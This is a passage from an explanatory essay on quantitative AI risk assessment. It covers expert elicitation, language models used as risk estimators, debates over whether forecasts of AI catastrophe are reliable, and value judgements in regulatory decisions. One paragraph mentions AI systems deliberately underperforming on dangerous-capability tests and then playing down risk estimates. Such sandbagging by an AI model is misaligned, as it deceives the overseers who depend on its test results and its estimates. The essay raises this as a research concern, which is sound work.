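where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible ones. If an attack will most likely cost \$2 million but could cost anything from \$1 million to \$12 million (invented figures), the mean is \$3.5 million.

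SaferAI's simulation also picks one expert at a time and uses that person's values for every factor, because averaging each factor separately can hide the fact that the same person is worried about several of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one of the regulator's experts puts $q$ at 0.5 and the risk from the rival's system at 3.5%, while another says 0.1 and 0.5%. The averages are 0.3 and 2%, which are the values the staff have been using, and multiplying them adds 0.6 percentage points to the risk of delay. But the first expert's figures add 1.75 points and the second's add 0.05, for an average of 0.9. The total risk under delay is then 1.1% instead of 0.8%, so releasing now, at 1.0%, becomes the safer option.

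Experts sometimes misread questions even when the procedure is careful. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, dropped two people's answers from an earlier pilot because those two had misinterpreted the questions. In the ransomware study, one expert gave a figure only a third as high as the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. In a comment on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about this kind of modelling, one of the modellers said that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently.

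The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from the others' should usually give a wide range, unless they know something the others don't. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of each expert's range and the distance of their best guess from the group's. It averaged 0.38, and for one expert it was only 0.08.

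A small test of the reviewers was more encouraging. Before sending one cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities to check, the SaferAI team falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is good evidence that he was paying attention. But the baseline figures describe attacks that have already happened, and a false estimate of how much a future AI system would help criminals would be much harder to spot.

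### Language models as estimators

One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI had a language model estimate the effect of AI in eight of its nine risk models. The team described five imaginary security specialists to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had it answer as each one. Murray and colleagues also ran it on the ransomware model that the nine experts had worked on, to compare its estimates with theirs.

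The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the damage from a success were all 70% too low, their product would be about 1/37 of the correct figure. In the full model, the experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the damage was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The language model also sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI system, although it had been told that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

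None of this shows that the humans were right. In SaferAI's earlier pilot, the organisers had found that human groups can differ widely. Eleven people agreed to attend a two-hour online workshop, and seven answered every question. The organisers split the participants into two groups, gave both the same material, and asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of AI systems of increasing ability. They told participants that the likelihood without AI was 25%. For each system, participants had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

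The two groups' answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, with one group lower throughout. When Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to GPT-5.1, its answers were 5 points from the higher group's, closer than the other human group's were. Claude Opus 4.1 gave estimates nearly 13 points above the higher group's. Each human group had three or four people by the end, so one confident person could account for much of the gap between the groups. Agreement with experts is therefore weak evidence of a model's quality until we know which experts it agrees with and how well they agree with each other.

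Lorenz and Fritz also tried a harder test, with known answers. They took published scores of AI systems on three security benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and had language models predict it from the rest. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions became much worse, and on two benchmarks they were no better than noise, so the language models had been using relevant knowledge. Predicting a test score from similar scores is still very different from predicting what criminals will do. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, so this isn't a fully independent check.

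The ranges were less reliable than the best guesses. They contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A panel of invented specialists also has little real diversity. On the ransomware questions, five personas on one language model differed by 2.4 points, and by only 0.5 after seeing a summary of each other's answers. The same persona on two different models differed by more than 4 points in both rounds.

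Using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI is also somewhat circular. Language models learn from the same public reports that specialists read, so the two may agree because they share a mistake. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They also point out that if AI systems deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, every risk model that relies on those tests will underestimate the risk. A language model that hid its abilities in this way might also play down what a given test score implies, which would lower the estimate further. Nobody has shown that this happened in these studies, but comparing the estimates with the test results couldn't reveal it.

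Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) find little consensus on how to show that simulated people can validly replace real ones in research on human behaviour. A better check in this field would be to publish predictions before an experiment on how much AI helps people carry out an attack, and the SaferAI team hopes to do that. Until then, language models seem most useful for a quick first pass that shows which questions are badly worded and which inputs experts should spend time on, and the regulator shouldn't let one supply the value of $q$.

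### Whether the evidence supports any number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that limits people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to those who doubt it. A forecaster could justify it with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of accurate forecasts. Computer security at least has records of past attacks, but they argue that forecasters of human extinction from AI have none of the three.

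Insurers can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents with mass deaths as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes judgement, and that forecasters have done well on political events that looked unique at the time. But they think human extinction caused by AI is much further from past experience than those events were.

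A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use these to work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments behave, and there is no comparable theory of either.

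That leaves the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record couldn't expose someone who systematically overestimates rare risks, and they support this with a calculation. Imagine two forecasters who know the true probability $p$ of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she calls a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred event. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Write $\varepsilon$ for the 1% floor. On an event with $p$ below $\varepsilon$, the accurate forecaster's expected advantage is

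$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

On every other event the two are equally good. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred separates the forecasters at all, and the average advantage over all events is about $\varepsilon^2/4$, or 0.000025. Luck matters far more, because the score on a single event typically varies by about 0.5. Averaging over $N$ events shrinks that noise in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For the noise to fall below an advantage of order $\varepsilon^2$, $N$ must be of order

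$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 100{,}000{,}000.$$

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the constant factors. With those factors included, the accurate forecaster needs about two billion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the number of forecasts needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, or about a trillion.

However, the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get luckier events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and around 100,000 questions are enough. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, the number falls to roughly 1,000. This makes sense because about five of those 1,000 events would happen, whereas the cautious forecaster's figures imply ten. A tournament could therefore detect people who overestimate rare events by asking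 everyone about many rare events.

But nobody has 1,000 past events that resemble an AI catastrophe. Someone who is accurate about rare shipping accidents or bank failures might still be badly wrong about AI. So the objection depends mainly on the lack of a reference class, and the hundred million figure adds less than it seems to.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that the logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of her range. This last argument is weaker because, as they say in a footnote, her expected score is best when she reports the mean of her range. Someone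 who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% (invented figures) should report about 1%, and a regulator who decides by average outcomes would want that number.

### The 2022 tournament and later studies

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that the numbers are unreliable comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months making estimates and trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were:

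| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's. The upper quartile for the experts was at least 100 times the lower quartile for the superforecasters. If a law set a risk threshold at 1%, most of the experts' estimates would exceed it and most of the superforecasters' would not.

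Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. This is a problem for elicitation methods like IDEA and Delphi, which rely on people learning from each other's reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more if they had to choose, since trained forecasters have beaten subject experts in past research. That research was mostly about political events a few months or years ahead, so it's weak evidence for a question about AI in 2100.

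A newer study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that the estimates were for 2028 and that participants also considered how precautions would change the risk.

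This is much closer to what a regulator needs, because she can find out whether a system passes the virology test, and the gap of 1.2 percentage points measures how much the experts think passing it matters. But the study is about a catastrophe well short of extinction, so it doesn't settle the argument over the tournament's figures. Large human-caused epidemics are also rare, and nobody has a record of predicting them well.

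Averaging over a larger panel cancels mistakes that differ from one expert to the next, but not mistakes they all share. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and had them rate 24 risks. Even in a panel that large, experts who read the same papers and work at similar places may share many mistakes.

### A reply from Metaculus

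A product manager at Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts from the public, published a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She first argues that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. She asks by how much. A reader of their essay similarly argued that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it should also be too uncertain to show that restrictions are a mistake.

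She also argues that probabilities help people reason about events without a clear reference class, because people can say what would change their minds. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise his estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second thinks the attack is 80% likely and would move only to 10.2%.

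The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards, is already one in 100,000, ten times his stated total. But the inconsistency rather supports her case, because nobody could have caught it if he had said that extinction was "extremely unlikely" and that an attack would make him "somewhat more worried".

To show that such forecasts can be useful, she cites those of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The average forecast on Metaculus was 34% in mid-December and reached 70% two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. This is one success, over a few months, when troops were visibly gathering at the border. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that people can forecast political events. She suggests that we can judge people on shorter-term AI questions and trust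 those who do well, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones. They disagree over whether success on those questions is any reason to trust forecasts of extinction, and she gives no evidence in her reply that it is.

So she has a good answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that putting numbers on these beliefs is a "charade", but not to the claim that nobody can tell whose numbers are right.

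### How officials respond to numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and that officials then reduce those numbers to vague fears again. They mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and described this as optimistic. They would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

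In survey experiments published in 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals assessments of a proposed action, with probabilities in numbers for some and in words for others. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information, although many officials had assumed that numbers would make decision makers overconfident. When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, though, using numbers did make them more overconfident, and the least accurate people were affected most.

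This suggests that it is less dangerous for the regulator to give her board a number than to ask its members to invent one. But the experiments used hypothetical security decisions, so they provide little evidence about how a board would treat the difference between 0.5% and 1.0%.

Words are too imprecise to replace numbers for such small probabilities. Most people would call both 0.3% and 1.5% "very unlikely", which would hide the fivefold increase that the biosecurity experts predicted. The same label would hide the difference between a 0.8% risk under delay and a 1.0% risk under release, which is the whole case for waiting in the staff's model. People also disagree about what the words mean. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers to put numbers on common phrases, their answers for the same phrase could be far apart.

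### Recording the reasons

The critic's second claim is that modellers discard the reasons behind their numbers. One possible answer comes from Friedman and Zeckhauser, who have proposed describing confidence in a forecast separately from its probability, by stating how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Stating how much the estimate could change would distinguish an expert who has found a fixable flaw in the safeguards from one who thinks such safeguards never hold for long. A regulator deciding whether to spend a year on tests needs to know this most.

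The simplest method is to keep each expert's written reasons with their estimate. Lorenz and Fritz found this useful when their language models underestimated the ransom that AI-assisted criminals would collect. The briefing said that 30% of victims paid and that those who did paid \$550,000 on average. The question asked for the average payment among victims who paid, but the written reasons showed that four of the five simulated experts in each panel had multiplied the two figures. Without those reasons, the low estimates would have looked like a real disagreement about crime. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

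The staff can also use the experts' reasons to decide what to investigate. Suppose the expert who put $q$ at 0.5 had heard that the rival was already booking advertising for a launch, and the one who said 0.1 had not. The staff could check whether the rumour is true. If it is, both experts might say 0.5, which would make delay the riskier option. If it's false, both might say 0.1. The average of their original estimates, 0.3, is below the 0.4 threshold, even though both experts might be above it if they knew the rumour was true.

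Readers also need to know how strong an expert's reasons are. In 1990 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP, for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is, and the pedigree records how people produced it. Analysts usually score pedigree from 0 to 4 on questions such as whether anyone measured the quantity directly, how much data there was, and whether anyone has checked the result. A 10% failure rate based on hundreds of tests would score much higher than one based on a short conversation.

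Modellers can put all this in a register of assumptions. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others that requires assessors to document their assumptions and uncertainty, and to place each risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability. The regulator's staff want to keep their probabilities, so they add a column for what would make them change each one. The entries are invented:

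| Input | Estimate | Main reason | Evidence | Revise if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the rival's chance of release if the regulator delays ($q$) | 0.3 | The rival wants the developer's customers but has set no date | Weak: second-hand reports | The rival announces a launch |
| Safeguards fail under heavy pressure | 0.3 | Testers broke an earlier version after a rushed launch | Moderate: one similar case | New test results arrive |
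| Risk of serious harm from the rival's system | 2% | The rival publishes few safety tests | Weak: no outside access | Independent testers get access |

The last column matters because AI changes quickly and people forget why they chose a number. It also keeps the developer from getting an inconvenient estimate quietly dropped as easily, since the staff have said in advance what would justify a change. Language models could make revision easier. When Lorenz and Fritz reran a study of melting ice sheets with observations from after 2018, GPT-5.1's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%.

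The history of nuclear safety gives some support for writing assumptions down. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study drew intense criticism and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But because the study's assumptions were explicit, reviewers could object to particular data and modelling choices, and later analysts could improve them. A careful written argument could have allowed some of the same criticism and improvement, but it would have been harder to see how much each assumption contributed to the total risk estimate.

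A register still loses much of the experts' reasoning. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the experts' written reasons averaged 234 characters, or about two sentences. Lorenz and Fritz sorted the reasons from the human and simulated panels into 11 patterns, such as pointing to a technical limit or starting from the baseline. After controlling for the panel and the question, they found that these patterns explained only about another 2% of the total variation in the estimates, so knowing what kind of reason someone gave did little more to predict their estimate. Some of what led an expert to say 20% instead of 40% may never have been written down.

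Some people also can't write down what they know. A former employee of the rival may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and an official may have seen secret intelligence. Anonymity helps them speak and stops junior experts from deferring to famous ones, but it also keeps the board from seeing who used to work for the developer. The staff could publish each expert's interests without naming the expert, though readers in a small field might guess who it is.

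Evidence grades have different weaknesses. A low pedigree score doesn't show whether a number is too high or too low, and a board that wants a single answer may ignore the score or average it with the others. The score also wouldn't show that an expert had given a higher number because she thought missing a real danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm.

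## Handling value judgements

If an expert raises her probability estimate because she fears missing a real danger, the estimate contains a value judgement that the regulator can't see. The staff's decision rule has separate terms for such judgements, $L$ (the loss if serious harm occurs) and $C$ (the cost of waiting a year), but the staff haven't yet given either a value.

Suppose they look into the rumour about the rival's launch, find little behind it, and settle on 0.2 for $q$. (This figure is invented, like the rest of the staff's numbers.) Releasing the system now still carries a 1.0% risk, and the risk under delay becomes

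$$0.2\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 0.6\%.$$

Waiting lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile when

$$0.004 \times L > C, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{L}{C} > 250.$$

Someone who thinks serious harm would be 100 times as bad as a year's wait should license the system now. Someone who thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad should delay, even if the two of them agree on every probability in the model. (The regulator who earlier wanted a reduction of at least 0.4 points before she would accept a delay was using a weight of 250, whether or not she thought of it that way.)

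To choose this weight, a board member has to decide which harms count, how to measure them, whose losses matter most, which mistakes are worse, and how much risk people should accept. Analysts often settle some of these questions before the board meets.

### Which harms, whose, and in what unit

Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that the word "risk" contains a value judgement, because a risk is a chance of something undesirable and somebody has to decide what is undesirable. European meat inspectors, for example, define risk as danger to public health and look for bacteria such as salmonella, so they can do their job correctly without learning anything about how the animals suffered.

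SaferAI's nine cyber models measure harm as economic damage in US dollars. Murray and colleagues say they chose dollars for simplicity and acknowledge that attacks can also cause psychological, reputational and physical harm, and sometimes deaths. They group hospitals with banks, shops and IT companies because all hold money or valuable data. If criminals lock the computers of a hospital and a retailer, and each loses \$2 million, the two attacks count equally, even if the hospital had to turn ambulances away.

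An analyst could convert deaths into dollars, as the US Department of Transportation does when it assesses safety rules. In recent years the department has valued each prevented death at about \$13 million, so ten deaths would add about \$130 million to the cost of the hospital attack. Many people dislike putting a price on a life, but counting only the financial losses in effect sets that price at zero.

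A total in dollars also doesn't show who lost the money. A \$10,000 phishing loss adds the same amount whether the victim is a pensioner who may never recover or a large bank that would be barely affected. The British Treasury's 2022 guidance on appraising public projects describes one correction, which gives more weight to people with lower incomes. Under its formula, a pound lost by someone on half the median income counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound lost by someone on the median. SaferAI's models could include similar weights, but the team would need to know who the victims were, and someone would have to defend the formula.

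Some harms are hard to compare on any scale. Fry, drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, gives the example of a regulator choosing between losing biodiversity and leaving people in poverty. Officials then fall back on their own sense of what is worse, which depends on their own lives, and Fry expects marginalised groups to lose out. That is plausible, but Fry concedes that there was still little evidence on how risk-based AI laws worked in practice. A method can also leave out harms it doesn't suit. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for bias, so a regulator who relied on it alone would give bias no weight.

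Even the choice of summary figure involves values. An AI system that is certain to cause \$100 million of damage a year has the same expected annual damage as one with a 1% chance of causing \$10 billion. Many people would consider the second system worse, because a society can absorb a steady loss more easily than a sudden huge one. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage will exceed some amount. Banks already use similar figures. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects not to exceed on, say, 95% of days. Because value-at-risk does not show how large losses could be on the other 5%, banks also calculate the average loss on those days.

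### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Values also affect how much evidence people should demand for a claim, because the seriousness of wrongly accepting or rejecting it depends on those values. Philosophers call the chance of such an error inductive risk.

In 1953, Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that scientists have to make value judgements. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also asked how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain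 reaction, and why they had considered that degree of certainty sufficient.

A tester who has to pass or fail an AI system's safeguards is in the position Rudner described. Suppose that passing faulty safeguards would be $K$ times as bad as failing sound ones, and that the tester puts the probability of a fault at $p$. She should pass them only if

$$pK < 1 - p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{1}{K+1}.$$

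If $K$ is 100, she can pass safeguards that have a 0.5% chance of being faulty. If $K$ is 1,000, that chance must be below 0.1%, so she would fail the safeguards on the same test results.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people act on those probabilities, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. He pointed out that the same batch of polio vaccine might go to a doctor treating a child or to a vet treating a monkey, and no single verdict on its safety would suit both. Similarly, a tester who reports a 0.5% chance of a fault in an AI system can help both a regulator considering a public release and a university that wants to run the system on an isolated computer.

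AI risk modellers more or less hope to keep probability estimates separate from value judgements, which is good advice for an expert who shades her estimate. If she believes the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing but says 20% to be careful, and the board then chooses a weight of 1,000 for the same reason, the calculation counts caution twice.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey disagreed, since a person can be 70% confident of rain without accepting any further claim about her own confidence. Jeffrey seems right about one person's single belief. But a risk estimate results from many earlier choices, and Heather Douglas based her answer on those choices in 2000.

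Douglas looked at research on whether dioxin causes cancer. Between 1978 and 1990, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline. Counting all of these as cancer may make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, while counting none may make it look safer. Pathologists have to choose how to count them before anyone can calculate a probability, so a scientist who reports only the probability has still taken a position on which mistake is worse.

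AI test results can be borderline. The hypothetical systems in SaferAI's questions either solve a task reliably or usually fail at it, but a real system might solve one six times in ten. If the analyst decides that the system can't do the task, she may underestimate the danger, because an attacker who can try three times would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once (assuming the attempts are independent). If she decides that it can, she may overestimate how much it helps with attacks that allow only one attempt.

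The larger simplifications in SaferAI's cyber models also involve value judgements. Murray and colleagues leave out safeguards because people still break those of the best systems. They also leave out most new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Both choices raise the estimates, while the missing leak term and the lack of a separate estimate for rare, extremely costly attacks lower them. All four choices are defensible, and there is no sign that the team made any of them to get a particular answer. But someone who worried more, or less, about false alarms could reasonably have chosen differently.

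The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended a position close to Jeffrey's. He suggests that scientists hedge by reporting a range of results wide enough to cover all the doubtful assumptions, rather than choosing between them. This would work well for the six-in-ten system, since the analyst could run the model both ways. But she would still have to decide how wide to make the range, and a very wide one may be useless.

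Douglas's case that modellers can't keep values out altogether is stronger than the case against it. But she hasn't shown that the remaining influence is large, and for some estimates it may be trivial. Her argument also doesn't excuse an expert who adjusts an estimate to suit her values. Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence is enough, but not to replace evidence. An expert who wants a delay can ask for more tests before she calls the safeguards sound, but she can't treat her wish for a delay as evidence that they are broken.

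### Dividing the work

Touzet and colleagues propose a way to separate estimates from values. Regulators would require developers to build risk models, independent experts would audit them, and the regulator would compare the results with a level of risk that society had decided in advance to tolerate. The SaferAI team leaves policymakers to set that level and says such questions call for democratic deliberation. It also admits that quantifying a risk always involves judgement, and warns that people tend to give precise-looking numbers too much weight.

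American regulators of toxic chemicals have long worked with a similar division. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended clearly distinguishing the assessment of risks from decisions about what to do about them. But the committee also found dozens of points within an assessment where the science didn't settle which assumption to use, such as how to estimate the effects of a small dose in people from those of a large dose in rats. It recommended that the government publish guidelines for those choices, so that analysts wouldn't make them case by case. Officials would then be involved before the analysts began as well as after they finished.

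Touzet and colleagues' proposal needs something similar. If a developer reports harm in dollars, policymakers can set a limit in dollars, but someone else has already decided to count a death only by its financial cost. The developer also gains from a low estimate. An auditor can correct mistakes, but may find every borderline choice reasonable. If a hypothetical model contained ten such choices, and the developer made each in a way that lowered the estimate by 10%, together they would cut it by about 65%.

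The SaferAI paper shows how hard it is to keep risk modelling separate from value judgements. Touzet and colleagues leave risk tolerance to policymakers, but then argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. That is a claim about how much risk to tolerate, although they openly present it as their own, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a finding.

The regulator could adopt most of the proposal if her board first chose which harms to count, the unit for measuring them, and the assumptions to use in doubtful cases. The board would also have to meet again when the analysts found a doubtful case nobody had foreseen. This would be slower, and the members would need to learn enough about the model to understand their choices.

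### Who defines existential risk

The staff have not yet defined "serious harm". Researchers often use the term "existential risk" for the worst outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it to cover human extinction and anything that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential for desirable future development. This definition might exclude a war that killed billions, if civilisation later recovered, and include a peaceful world that never developed much further.

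In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk, objected that a small group of researchers had built its own idea of a desirable future into the definition of existential risk. They called this outlook the techno-utopian approach because it puts great value on a vast, technologically advanced future population. Most people have never been asked whether they share it, though they would have to live with policies based on it. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from views about the ideal future, and to give the public more say in which risks to take.

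Carlsmith's argument shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the definition of catastrophe. He put the chance that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power at 5.4%. His 95% for the last premise, that this would be an existential catastrophe, is mostly a moral judgement about a world that AI systems control. Someone who gave such a world an even chance of being good would get a total of 2.7%. Someone who counted a disaster causing a trillion dollars of damage as a catastrophe would stop at the fourth premise, with 14%. These totals differ by a factor of five, even if the two agree about what people and AI systems will do.

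One reply to Cremer and Kemp is that people don't need techno-utopian values to care about these risks. The philosopher Toby Ord had already argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that concern for people alive today, duties to past generations and ordinary civic virtues all give reasons to prevent extinction. In 2023 Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts mainly the lives of present citizens, would justify far more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They thought democratic governments should go little further than that. This is quite a good answer to the charge of unusual values, but it relies on fairly high estimates of the risk, which others dispute.

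Another reply is that giving today's public more say wouldn't help people who can't take part, such as future generations and people in other countries. This is a fair point about voting, but it doesn't give a handful of researchers a better claim to speak for those people.

For a licensing decision, the regulator can avoid much of this dispute by describing specific events, such as "an attack that kills more than 1,000 people within a year". Choosing the number is still a value judgement, but a citizen can understand it and argue for a different one. The experts who estimate the probabilities would also all have the same event in mind.

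### Results for each set of values

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate result for each set of values and leave the choice to the board. For the staff's model, with invented weights, the results might look like this:

| Board member's view | Serious harm compared with a year's delay | Value of the lower risk, as a multiple of $C$ | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only financial losses | 100 times as bad | 0.4 | Release |
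| Also counts deaths and injuries | 1,000 times as bad | 4 | Delay |

The board can now see that its members disagree about values and that another month spent on the probabilities may not help. A member who can't decide between a weight of 400 and one of 5,000 doesn't have to, because any weight above 250 favours delay.

The two rows can share the same probabilities only if both members mean the same events by "serious harm". If the second member also counts smaller attacks that injure people, the staff have to estimate the risks again. The table can also grow quickly. Three views on which harms count, three on whose losses matter and three on how to treat doubtful evidence would make 27 rows, and an official who had already made up her mind could probably find a row to support her decision. The staff would have to leave some views out, which again raises the question of who chooses them.

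Some weights are so large that they make the calculation useless. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least $10^{16}$ future lives. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. If a board member took this view and used a weight of one billion, she would support a delay that lowered the risk by only two in a billion. The staff's estimates aren't accurate to a tenth of a percentage point, so her decision would depend on tiny effects that nobody can estimate. Those effects could also count against delay, because a lobbyist could suggest that the system has a one in 100 million chance of preventing human extinction, and she would have to take that seriously.

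Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. He is almost certainly lying, but if the reward is large enough, its expected value exceeds what is in the wallet. Most people think something has gone wrong with the reasoning, though they disagree about what. One suggestion is to ignore very small probabilities. But a regulator who ignored any risk below 0.2% would approve all fifty of the 0.1% risks in the earlier example, which add up to a combined risk of nearly 5%. Another suggestion is to cap how bad an outcome can be, but then, beyond some point, a much larger disaster counts as no worse.

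The objection is weak against the staff's figures, because a reduction of 0.4 percentage points isn't tiny and a board member could choose a weight of 1,000 without thinking about the distant future. It is much stronger against anyone who defends a policy by multiplying a one-in-a-million probability by the value of all future generations.

### Scoring several criteria

A board that doesn't want to express everything as a single loss could use multi-criteria decision analysis. Its members list the things they care about, score each option from 0 to 100 on each one, and give each criterion a weight. An option's total is

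$$V = \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is its score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion. The study of the Santa Barbara oil platforms was an analysis of this kind.

As an invented example, suppose the board gives safety a weight of 40%, getting the system's benefits a year sooner 45%, and giving smaller firms time to catch up 15%. On each criterion, the better option scores 100 and the worse one 0. Delay is better for safety and for smaller firms, so it scores 55 and release scores 45. If the board decides that helping smaller firms isn't its job and drops that criterion, release leads by 45 to 40. The board still has to decide which concerns count, but it does so openly.

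Choosing weights in the abstract can mislead a board. It might agree that safety matters more than speed and give safety a weight of 70%. Since delay scores 100 on safety and release scores 0, delay wins. It would win by the same margin if it lowered the risk by 0.004 percentage points instead of 0.4, because the scores record only which option is safer. The analyst should ask the board how much this reduction in risk, from 1.0% to 0.6%, matters compared with having the system a year earlier. The board must then compare $L$ and $C$ again, although it may find the question easier in this form.

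A tool with some of these features already exists for AI legislation. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score bills on safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They argue that no policy analysis can be neutral about values, so analysts should make their choices visible and open to challenge. They also note that officials have begun to score bills with commercial language models, whose answers vary with the prompt and whose assumptions are hard to see. They measure how strongly a bill emphasises each goal and deliberately don't judge whether the bill would work or is desirable. Their tool could show the regulator that a licensing rule emphasises security much more than rights, but she couldn't use it to choose between release and delay.

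In an ordinary weighted sum, a high enough score on one criterion can make up for a very low score on another. Someone who believes that no economic benefit could justify a violation of basic rights will reject the method however carefully the board chooses its weights.

### Absolute prohibitions

Lawmakers can rule out trade-offs on some practices by banning them. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases. A company can't escape either ban by showing large benefits.

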